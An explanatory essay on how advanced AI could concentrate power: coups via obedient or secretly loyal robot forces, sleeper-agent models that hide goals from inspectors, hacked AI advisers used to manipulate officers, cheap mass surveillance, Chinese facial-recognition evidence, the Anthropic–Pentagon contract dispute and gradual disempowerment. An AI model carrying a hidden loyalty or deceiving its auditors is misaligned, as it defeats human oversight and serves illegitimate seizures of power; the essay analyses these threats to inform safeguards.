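| 100 | $1 million | 0.1% | $1,000 | $100,000 |

As the winning coalition (W) shrinks, the ruler can pay each supporter much more and still keep more of the money. Supporters also become more loyal because they have more to lose by switching sides. Everyone else does worse, because a small coalition will usually prefer cash to public works. A $10 million waterworks costs each of 10,000 supporters $1,000 in lost payments, but it costs each of 100 supporters $100,000.

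Loyalty also depends on S, the number of people who could serve in the coalition. If S were only 200 and the coalition had 100 members, each supporter would have a 50% chance of a place in the rival's coalition, and the ruler would have to pay $50 million in total to keep all 100 loyal.

Political scientists disagree about how much of real politics this theory explains. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that faulty statistical methods exaggerated the theory's success, while a review for the Independent Institute found the statistical evidence supportive. The dispute matters less here because the argument about AI relies only on the theory's starting point, that rulers must keep the support of some people.

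AI could make W much smaller by doing the work of soldiers and officials. But somebody would still have to run the data centres and hold the passwords. If 20 engineers could do that job and the ruler needed ten of them, those ten would be in as strong a position as the 100 supporters chosen from only 200 candidates. To depend on nobody, the ruler would have to replace the engineers with AI too.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

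In April 2025, the AI strategy research institute Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report describes how a few people could use AI to seize or keep power. It deals with AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills this requires, such as weapons design, planning and hacking. Davidson and his co-authors think such AI would raise the risk of a coup even in established democracies.

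One way AI could let a few people seize or keep power is through AI staff that are openly loyal to whoever heads an institution. This loyalty can arise without anyone planning a coup. For example, an army under pressure from a foreign rival might buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without a clear rule for cases where the two conflict. In some of those cases, the robots would follow an illegal order. Writing a better rule is hard because leaders do have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the courts, parliament and president may disagree about what the law requires.

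A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The Forethought team thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. Once AI does most of the company's research, the executive could instruct it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Years later, an army might buy a system descended from those models. Its inspectors would have to detect tampering from long before they were involved, in a model that is trying to pass their tests. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But in 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because so many people would have to help.

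Their remaining concern is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs may leave only a few developers able to build it, and a government might merge those into a single national project. Executives or officials could then reserve the strongest models for themselves on security grounds. The report estimates that by 2030 one company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level AI, if each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. Since the copies never sleep, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. If each copy needed a thousand times more computation, they would do the work of 5 to 50 million people, which is still far more than any conspiracy in history has had.

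### From obedient AI to a coup

The report by Davidson and his co-authors counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening, so a group would not have to control every robot in the country. The report describes four routes that use military AI and a fifth that doesn't need it.

| Route | What happens | What must exist first | Main safeguard proposed |
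|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Robot forces obey one leader, even when the order is illegal | Widely used autonomous forces | Divide command among many officers |
| Secret loyalty | Robot forces obey someone outside the chain of command | Widely used autonomous forces and a loyalty that inspectors miss | Buy from several independent AI developers |
| Hacking | An attacker disables some robot forces and takes over others | Widely used autonomous forces and a large lead in hacking | Use the best AI to secure military systems before deployment |
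| Secret build-up | A company or official has AI design and manufacture a private army | Automated research and factories | Government oversight of AI weapons research |
| Conventional coup or *backsliding* (a leader's gradual removal of checks on their power) | Plotters use AI for strategy, propaganda, selective prosecution or deceiving officers | Much better AI than their opponents have | Share advanced AI widely and bar partisan use by government |

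Tom Davidson, interviewed in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power: subverting an existing army, building a new one, and using elected office to dismantle checks and balances.

Many of the proposed safeguards have to work against the head of an AI company as well as outsiders. The Forethought team wants companies to train models to refuse help with coups and with planting secret loyalties. It also recommends that several people review all the code used in developing a model, and that separate teams control different stages of the work. Companies would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that later changes can be detected. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty planted before it was made. To detect one, independent auditors would need access to the training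 data, the code and the model's internal workings.

For autonomous weapons, the report suggests an off-switch that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement and, more tentatively, a ban on using the weapons against a country's own citizens. With such a ban, human soldiers would have to deal with any uprising at home, and they could still refuse orders.

### What would it cost to watch everyone?

Dictatorships have traditionally needed a great many people to keep power. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to BStU, the agency that looked after its files. In a country of 16 million people (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008), that was one employee for every 176 people, or one employee or collaborator for every 57. The Gestapo had roughly one officer for every 10,000 citizens, as Katja Hoyer notes in the *Spectator*.

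Part of this workforce read the mail. Stasi staff in postal uniforms filtered letters at all 15 of the country's sorting offices, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive. Arno Polzin writes in the Bundesarchiv's *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei* that the department responsible had just over 500 employees in Berlin and three times as many in the regions, or about 2,000 in total. According to a Stasi thesis, one evaluator could read about 800 items a day. Polzin doubts that anyone could keep this up, given the different handwriting and the growing list of things to look for.

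Suppose, generously, that all 2,000 employees spent all their time reading and that each read 800 letters a day. Together they would read 1.6 million letters a day. Developers usually charge for language models by the *token*, a word or word fragment. If each letter takes 500 tokens, including the instructions and a short verdict, a model would use 800 million tokens to process the same letters. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $800. At ten times that price, it would cost $8,000, or $4 for each employee's daily workload.

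The gap is just as wide for telephone calls. Polzin estimates that in the late 1980s the Stasi could have tapped at most 4,000 conversations at once, and it had far too few staff to analyse them. Running around the clock, those taps would produce 96,000 hours of speech a day. An hour of speech is perhaps 12,000 tokens, so a model could read the transcripts for about $1,150 a day, excluding the cost of transcription. At the same price, reading 5,000 tokens a day from each of 16 million people would cost about $29 million a year, or less than $2 per person.

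These sums leave out computers, storage and the work of obtaining the messages, which encryption can make difficult. Paper letters would also need scanning, though most private messages now start out digital. More importantly, a model that can read every message may still misjudge some of them. Suppose that one letter in 10,000 comes from a real dissident, and that a model catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. From 1.6 million letters, it would flag 144 from dissidents and about 16,000 from innocent people. A second, more careful model could recheck the flagged letters cheaply, but it might repeat many of the same mistakes. A cruel enough regime might not care, because fear of a false accusation also keeps people quiet.

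The East German regime fell even though it knew a great deal about its opponents. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed forces waiting there let them pass. Citizens began occupying Stasi offices in December and stormed its Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. The regime could not count on its own men to shoot its opponents. Forces that never refuse an order would remove that obstacle, and they might be far more useful to a threatened ruler than better surveillance.

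### Could such a regime last indefinitely?

*Lock-in* happens when a state of affairs, such as a regime, becomes very hard to reverse. Totalitarian states have not yet come close to it. They have usually fallen to war, resistance or a failed succession, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the most important of these. After Mao Zedong died, for example, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives and began to open up the economy. Caplan argued in a 2005 Econlib post that totalitarian states that exist alongside freer ones have to expose future leaders to demoralising comparisons. A world government would have no freer neighbours for its future leaders to compare it with.

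Advanced AI might help counter all of these threats. Surveillance and robot police could put down resistance, and a country with a large enough technological lead might have no foreign army to fear. On succession, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that people could store a detailed description of their goals digitally, so that the goals wouldn't gradually change as they do when one generation teaches the next. AI systems could then consult the stored version, correct errors in their own copies and keep pursuing the goals after the founders' deaths. They think an institution run this way could last for millions of years if it had enough power to defend itself.

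A regime is unlikely to last a thousand years unless its yearly risk of collapse is very low. At 1% a year, its chance of lasting that long is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.07%. AI would have to reduce every serious threat enough to meet that limit, including threats the founders never imagined.

The AI would also have to remain loyal, and a dictator would face the same difficulties as anyone else in giving it the right goal. A system trained to obey a ruler may have learned to obey whoever holds office, and the two goals would produce the same behavior until someone else took over. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes, 2021), Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and admits that his main discussion of it was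 "pretty hand-wavy".

In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He called this a guess. It predates modern AI, and nobody can check it against a record of similar forecasts. A permanent regime may be possible in principle, but there is no good basis yet for saying how likely one is.

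### Who could stop a coup?

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a military coup as a coordination problem. Most officers dread fighting their own colleagues, so they try to join whichever side they expect the others to join. Plotters who capture a broadcasting station can announce that they have already won. If enough officers believe them, those officers join the plotters and the coup succeeds.

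A small change in expectations can determine whether an army backs a coup. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 1, backing a failed coup at −4 and opposing a successful one at −2. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, backing it is worth 5*p* − 4 and opposing it is worth 1 − 3*p*. The officer should join once *p* passes 62.5%. If every officer's estimate rises from 60% to 65%, the army will switch from staying loyal to backing the coup.

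Plotters could use AI to push expectations over that line. In one Forethought scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the conspirators hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support. This is more worrying than a fake broadcast, which doesn't prove that the plotters hold a building, as capturing a radio station did. Officers who know about deepfakes also have good reason to distrust a video, but they might not think to distrust software they have used every day for years. It would help to buy AI advisers from several suppliers and to give officers a way to contact other units that doesn't pass through an AI.

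Robot soldiers would change the coordination problem more fundamentally, because a thousand copies of one model don't need to predict what the others will do. Coordination would still matter wherever human units remained or different companies supplied different parts of the force, which is a strong reason to keep some human units and more than one supplier.

The technological lead a group would need depends on its route to power. A head of state whose robot army obeys illegal orders needs no lead. A developer that builds a secret loyalty into its AI only has to stay ahead of the auditors, who may be working with weaker models and limited access. Hackers would need a much larger lead because they have to break into many well-defended systems at once, though according to the report, robots designed in a hurry by one company's AI may share the same flaws. A secret private army requires the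 largest lead, since it takes factories and materials as well as clever designs.

Time alone is a poor measure of a lead in AI. If AI made research ten times faster, a company six months ahead would have a lead equal to five years of progress at the old speed. But some physical work, such as waiting for concrete to set, would take as long as before, and a rival government that noticed the construction could send in the army it already has.

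Courts and engineers can also obstruct a seizure of power. A court can declare it illegal, but depends on armed people to obey the ruling. Engineers are in a stronger position while companies still need them, because they can spot and report suspicious changes to a model. They lose much of that power once AI can do their jobs, so Forethought wants companies to keep human teams in charge of separate stages of development even after full automation becomes possible.

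Davidson and his co-authors accept that a determined leader could remove all these safeguards. But they argue that some are hard for one person to undo, such as contract terms between a government and its AI supplier, and that other powerful people would resist losing their own access or influence. They also expect many would-be dictators to act only if an easy chance comes along. Finally, they argue that even powerful people should want strong protections now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This last argument seems most likely to fail with people who already expect to be in charge, who are also the people it most needs to persuade.

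### Which parts depend on AI that doesn't exist yet?

The Forethought team wrote in April 2025 that all three of its risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available. AI has since come closest to the capabilities the report describes in hacking, where two OpenAI models have broken into AISI's undefended test network. Seizing thousands of military machines from an alert defender would be much harder.

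Other premises are still far from being met. No army has robots that can fully replace its soldiers, so three of the four military routes aren't possible yet. The secret private army would need factories that can design and build weapons without human workers. Secret loyalties are harder to assess, because a successful one would have gone unnoticed. The report calls the overall risk "alarmingly high", but its scenarios show only that several routes are plausible, not how large the risk is.

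Governments could use AI to read private messages on a mass scale without any further technical breakthrough, and the same is true of some methods of democratic backsliding. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, such as the power to audit every donor to an opposition party. A leader with obedient software could start using those powers selectively, without deploying the army or removing any judges.

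## Has AI already strengthened authoritarian control?

Surveillance is the part of the power-concentration scenario that researchers can already check against events. The best evidence comes from China, where police have been buying facial-recognition software for more than a decade and many of the contracts are public.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues linked almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They identified 28,023 contracts in which the police or other security bodies bought from makers of facial-recognition software. They made quarter-by-quarter comparisons of prefectures, which are administrative areas that usually centre on a city.

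More unrest led to more security purchases. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a common unit for how much something varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so the team compared each prefecture with its own past and accounted for national trends, local income, population and tax revenue. The timing also supports a causal link, since purchases rose only slightly before an episode of unrest and jumped in the quarter after it.

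Beraja and colleagues used weather to account for factors they couldn't measure that might have influenced both unrest and police purchases. Weather affects how easily people can gather and how easily police can reach them, but it doesn't depend on a police department's purchasing plans. An algorithm selected the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. Using only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the team estimated a larger effect on purchases, about 0.38. That figure depends on how the method randomly splits the data, and the median over 100 splits was 0.24, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Weather alone predicted neither purchases nor much of the unrest, so the method relies heavily on the information about unrest elsewhere.

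It is harder to tell whether the software works, because police buy it where they have had trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. The researchers instead asked whether weather that favours unrest produces less of it where police already own more of the software. In simplified form, their model is

unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × software + *c* × (weather × software) + local and national adjustments

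with the first three quantities measured in standard deviations from their averages. In the baseline version, *a* is 0.918 and *c* is −0.227. In a prefecture with an average stock of software, a one-unit rise in favourable weather therefore raises unrest by 0.918. Where the stock is one standard deviation above average, the same weather raises it by 0.691, a quarter less. The margin of error is wide, from almost no reduction to about half. A similar rise in the combined stock of software and high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

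Facial-recognition software bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools for purposes other than public security had no clear effect on unrest. This counts against the idea that prefectures with more software just had better-run governments. Recent unrest didn't weaken the effect of the weather either, as it might have if protests had provoked a general crackdown. But police departments chose how much software to buy, and some other change in local policing could have accompanied their purchases. The news records are another possible weakness, since officials who get better at identifying protesters may also get better at keeping protests out of the news. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship seems a less likely explanation.

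The study also found that a year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer officers and placing more of their recruits in desk jobs rather than on patrol. This suggests that a ruler may need fewer people. The security contracts also helped pay for innovation that made further repression easier. Within two years of winning a first contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a software company had released about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. It was also three times as likely to start exporting, though exports were rare, with only 176 deals found among 7,837 firms.

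### What the police do with the data

The most extreme documented use of this technology is in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China where the authorities began detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale in 2017. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that the system flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or carrying a phone registered to someone else. An officer then received instructions through the app to investigate.

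The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, according to leaked bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as the *China Cables*. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to detention camps that they called training centres, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. High rates of false alarms limit automated surveillance elsewhere, but they did little to restrain officials who were willing to lock up most of the people it flagged.

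A rule about electricity use hardly needs AI, and officers had to type much of the information into the app themselves. The authorities used the platform to decide whom to visit next, but they still needed a vast police force to make the visits, as well as camps to hold the people they took away. Xinjiang therefore shows that software can make a large repressive workforce more effective, but offers little evidence that software could replace one.

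Language models may reduce the work of censorship more directly. In *The Party's AI* (December 2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, reported that AI now does much of the work of finding and deleting banned posts on Chinese platforms, though human reviewers still supply the political judgement that the software lacks. It also described AI tools in Chinese policing, courts and prisons, and work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which could let the state monitor conversations that few of its censors can read. This research documents what Chinese agencies and companies are building and using, but it doesn't measure the effect on dissent.

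Surveillance can also change how much a regime relies on repression rather than public services to stay in power. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu argues that dictators who can't tell opponents from loyal citizens have to keep nearly everyone content, for example by providing public services. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, a dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that installed digital surveillance systems with counties that didn't, before and after the installations. Security spending and arrests of activists rose in the counties with the systems, while the provision of public goods fell. The comparison assumes that the two groups of counties would otherwise have followed similar paths. If that assumption holds, surveillance also harms people who would never have protested, because the government provides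 less for them.

### Beyond China

Other governments use facial recognition against peaceful critics too. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found him within days, and a court fined him. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights concluded that police had used facial recognition to identify and catch him, violating his rights to privacy and free expression. This is only one arrest, but it shows that a government may now need little effort to punish someone who protests alone.

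Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other states to import it and more likely to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. In a 2023 version of the study, Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in imports of AI from the United States or of other advanced technologies from China. Something specific to Chinese surveillance AI therefore seems to attract these buyers.

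The importing countries' political institutions tended to get worse over the same period. This is weaker evidence than the weather comparison within China, because a government that has decided to suppress its opponents may buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time. The cameras would then not have caused the decline, even if they later made it harder to reverse.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

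Police in democracies use the same kind of software, and it makes some of the same errors. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested the wrong man, Robert Williams, for stealing watches from a shop. Facial-recognition software had matched blurred security footage to an old driving-licence photograph of him. Police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

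Williams sued with help from the American Civil Liberties Union. In a 2024 settlement, the Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a facial-recognition match, and not to build a photo line-up from a match without independent evidence. People whom the Xinjiang platform flagged by mistake had no court where they could win such a rule. Williams could sue only because he found out how the police had identified him, so this kind of legal remedy is much less useful against surveillance that its targets never discover.

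### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits in advance through its contracts with governments, which is one of the safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors recommend. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested one set of these contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely undisputed timeline.

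US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

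Dario Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law could still allow dangerous uses. On weapons, he said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could have grave consequences. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

The Department held that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also warned that a hostile supplier might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people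 should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument about power concentration, since voters can't remove the head of an AI company.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

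The Department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. Lin also stressed that the Department could choose any supplier it liked.

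A federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court compared a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the danger of judges managing military AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, having called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May (AP, 2026).

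Lin and Katsas gave weight to different risks. A company that can't access a model after delivery still trains the next one, and could in principle build a hidden fault into it. This resembles the fear of secret loyalties, except that here the government suspected its supplier. But Lin noted that the Department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before use, and that the government's record didn't explain why those tests would be inadequate.

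The appeals ruling lets the Department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that officials were already preparing to move all classified work to other models by October. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Later that month, Vincent reported that 17 former officials from both parties had backed the request, warning that the ruling put every defence contractor at risk. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case because it has reversed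 pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute was over what a contract should permit. The California timeline includes no case of the Department using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, so the dispute isn't evidence that AI has already strengthened such surveillance. It does show how weak a single supplier's refusal can be. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. The company's limits also existed only in the contract, and it couldn't check whether the Department followed them because it couldn't see what the Department asked Claude to do. Still, the refusal forced the government to defend its position in public and in court, which a clerk who quietly declined an order could rarely have achieved.

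### Why digital repression may be weaker than it looks

A contract records what the police ordered but may reveal little about how well the technology works. In one 2018 contract in Beraja and colleagues' data, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system to cover at least 30 million people, about three times the population of Harbin, the province's largest city. The figure may describe the capacity of a database rather than the number of people the system could reliably recognise. Sellers have good reason to exaggerate, and so do officials who want to impress their superiors. The weather results are valuable partly because they don't depend on anyone's description of the product.

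Frightened people hide what they think, which creates another problem for a regime's AI. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that censorship and self-censorship leave it with poor data to learn from. A model trained on little honest criticism may fail to recognise it, or may mistakenly treat silence as support. This matters much more for judging opinions than for recognising faces, which are harder to hide. Facial recognition may therefore go on working in a society where people are too afraid to answer a survey truthfully.

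In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace extend the argument to rulers. Dictators have always received flattering reports from subordinates who fear them. If officials train AI on those reports, the system will repeat the same errors but make them seem scientifically objective, and rulers may trust it more than they would an adviser. Democracies have their own problems with AI, but their leaders get bad news from elections and a free press that they can't easily ignore. A deluded government can make disastrous decisions about food, disease or war. It may still be very effective at arresting its critics, so this argument gives more reason to expect bad government than a quick collapse.

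Protests in China in 2022 showed both the uses and limits of surveillance. In late November, after a deadly fire in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, people in several cities protested against the country's strict Covid lockdowns. Some of the first protests were in Ürümqi, one of the most closely watched cities in the world. Surveillance did not prevent the protests or lead the government to change its policy sooner. Police later traced and questioned some participants, but the government also dropped most of the lockdown rules within weeks.

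The Communist Party has governed China since 1949 and used soldiers to crush the protests of 1989, so China doesn't owe its political system to AI. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute the country's stability mainly to AI. Their results support the narrower claim that facial recognition has probably given an already powerful state some more control over local unrest. Together with Xu's findings, this is good evidence that the mechanism works in at least one country.

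All of these studies examine governments that already had police, courts and prisons, so they can't show whether AI would help a small group take power in the first place. The research on exports comes closest because it includes weak democracies whose institutions declined, but it doesn't establish that the technology caused the decline.

The evidence also covers much too short a period to show whether AI can make a regime permanent. The unrest data for China cover seven years, and even a fragile government with a 10% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 48% chance of surviving that long (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48).

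## Could power concentrate without anyone seizing it?

Ordinary people could lose much of their power without a coup, a police state or anyone breaking the law. In this slower version of the power-concentration scenario, companies and governments hand work to AI one task at a time because it is cheaper or does the work better. Each decision may be reasonable on its own, but employers and governments treat people well partly because they need them, and that reason weakens as they need fewer people.

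### What happens when institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways people keep large institutions working in their interest. They do it deliberately, through votes, strikes, boycotts and choices about what to buy. They also do it without trying, because economies, cultures and states run on human labour and thought, and break down if people fare too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this second way may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

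Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI did most of the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would make what those owners wanted. Suppose households receive $80 of an economy's $100 in income. If the economy grows twentyfold while their income doubles, they receive $160 of $2,000, or 8%. They are twice as rich but have much less say in what the economy produces. In a more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable.

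Customs, stories and beliefs have always needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat material themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. But people chose to spread those conversations, so Sydney is a weak example of a culture that no longer needs people.

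Governments had a reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed taxpayers, skilled workers and willing soldiers. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used automated police would lose much of that reason. Elections might continue, but AI would draft laws and advise politicians, and the results might be too complicated for citizens to challenge.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend on the government for money while it depended less on them. Competition also makes it hard to keep people in charge. A company that does so may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from military rivals. These problems could arise even if no single AI system were misaligned.

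The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every kind of work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. Even if a government needs people less, it may not serve them less. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions, partly because retirees vote. A defender of the argument could answer that workers support pensions because they expect to need them, and that there has never been a democracy in which most adults were economically unnecessary.

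### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, focuses more on the people and organisations that would control the AI. It compares future governments with *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes from their citizens. Such a government gains little by investing in its people.

Suppose a government takes in $100 and spends $5 of it on schools, and that closing them would eventually cut workers' earnings, and the tax on those earnings, by 10%. If $80 of the revenue comes from taxes on wages, closing the schools saves $5 but loses $8. If only $10 comes from wages, it saves $5 and loses $1. This is why Drago and Laine don't think parents' preference for human teachers is enough to keep teachers' jobs safe, since somebody still has to pay for the schools. An elected government would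 also have to answer to parents as voters.

Oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Autocrats who face a credible threat of revolt may build a welfare state to protect themselves, as most Gulf monarchies did. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to remove that threat.

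Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier studies mostly compared different countries, which may have had both oil and dictators for unrelated historical reasons. When they instead compared each country with its own past, they found no tendency for oil or minerals to undermine democracy. They reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2011, which used data going back to 1800.

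*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the data and found that whether oil hinders democracy depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross's explanation is that a few foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated its contracts. They also found a flaw in another argument against the resource curse. Haber and Menaldo had pointed out that most of 53 resource-reliant states became more democratic over time, but states without oil had made much more progress. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the field, says there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more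 durable.

This research supports part of the comparison, since a dictator with an independent income can probably hold out longer against demands for democracy. It is much weaker evidence that a new source of income would ruin an established democracy. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study in which countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage of oil discoveries.

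Who collects the money also matters. Income from AI now goes mainly to companies, as oil income did before the 1970s. According to Andersen and Ross, the trouble with oil began when governments could fund themselves from it. Drago and Laine argue that AI would be worse than oil because it could also replace soldiers and officials, and would never run out. They may be right, but the history of oil can't confirm it because no oil state has had those advantages.

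### How concentrated is AI today?

Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies own most of them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, mostly in chips it designed itself. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia, which, according to Epoch AI, gets about half its data-centre revenue from its four or five largest customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

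The leading AI developers are less dominant than the chip owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap heavily, so neither had a clear lead. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. This divides control between more companies, but it also gives the chip owners leverage over developers that some of them compete with.

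Developers of *open-weight* models publish the models' internal numbers so that anyone can download and run them. This makes it harder for a few companies to keep a capability to themselves. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models vary with the test. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The July figure is AISI's, as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

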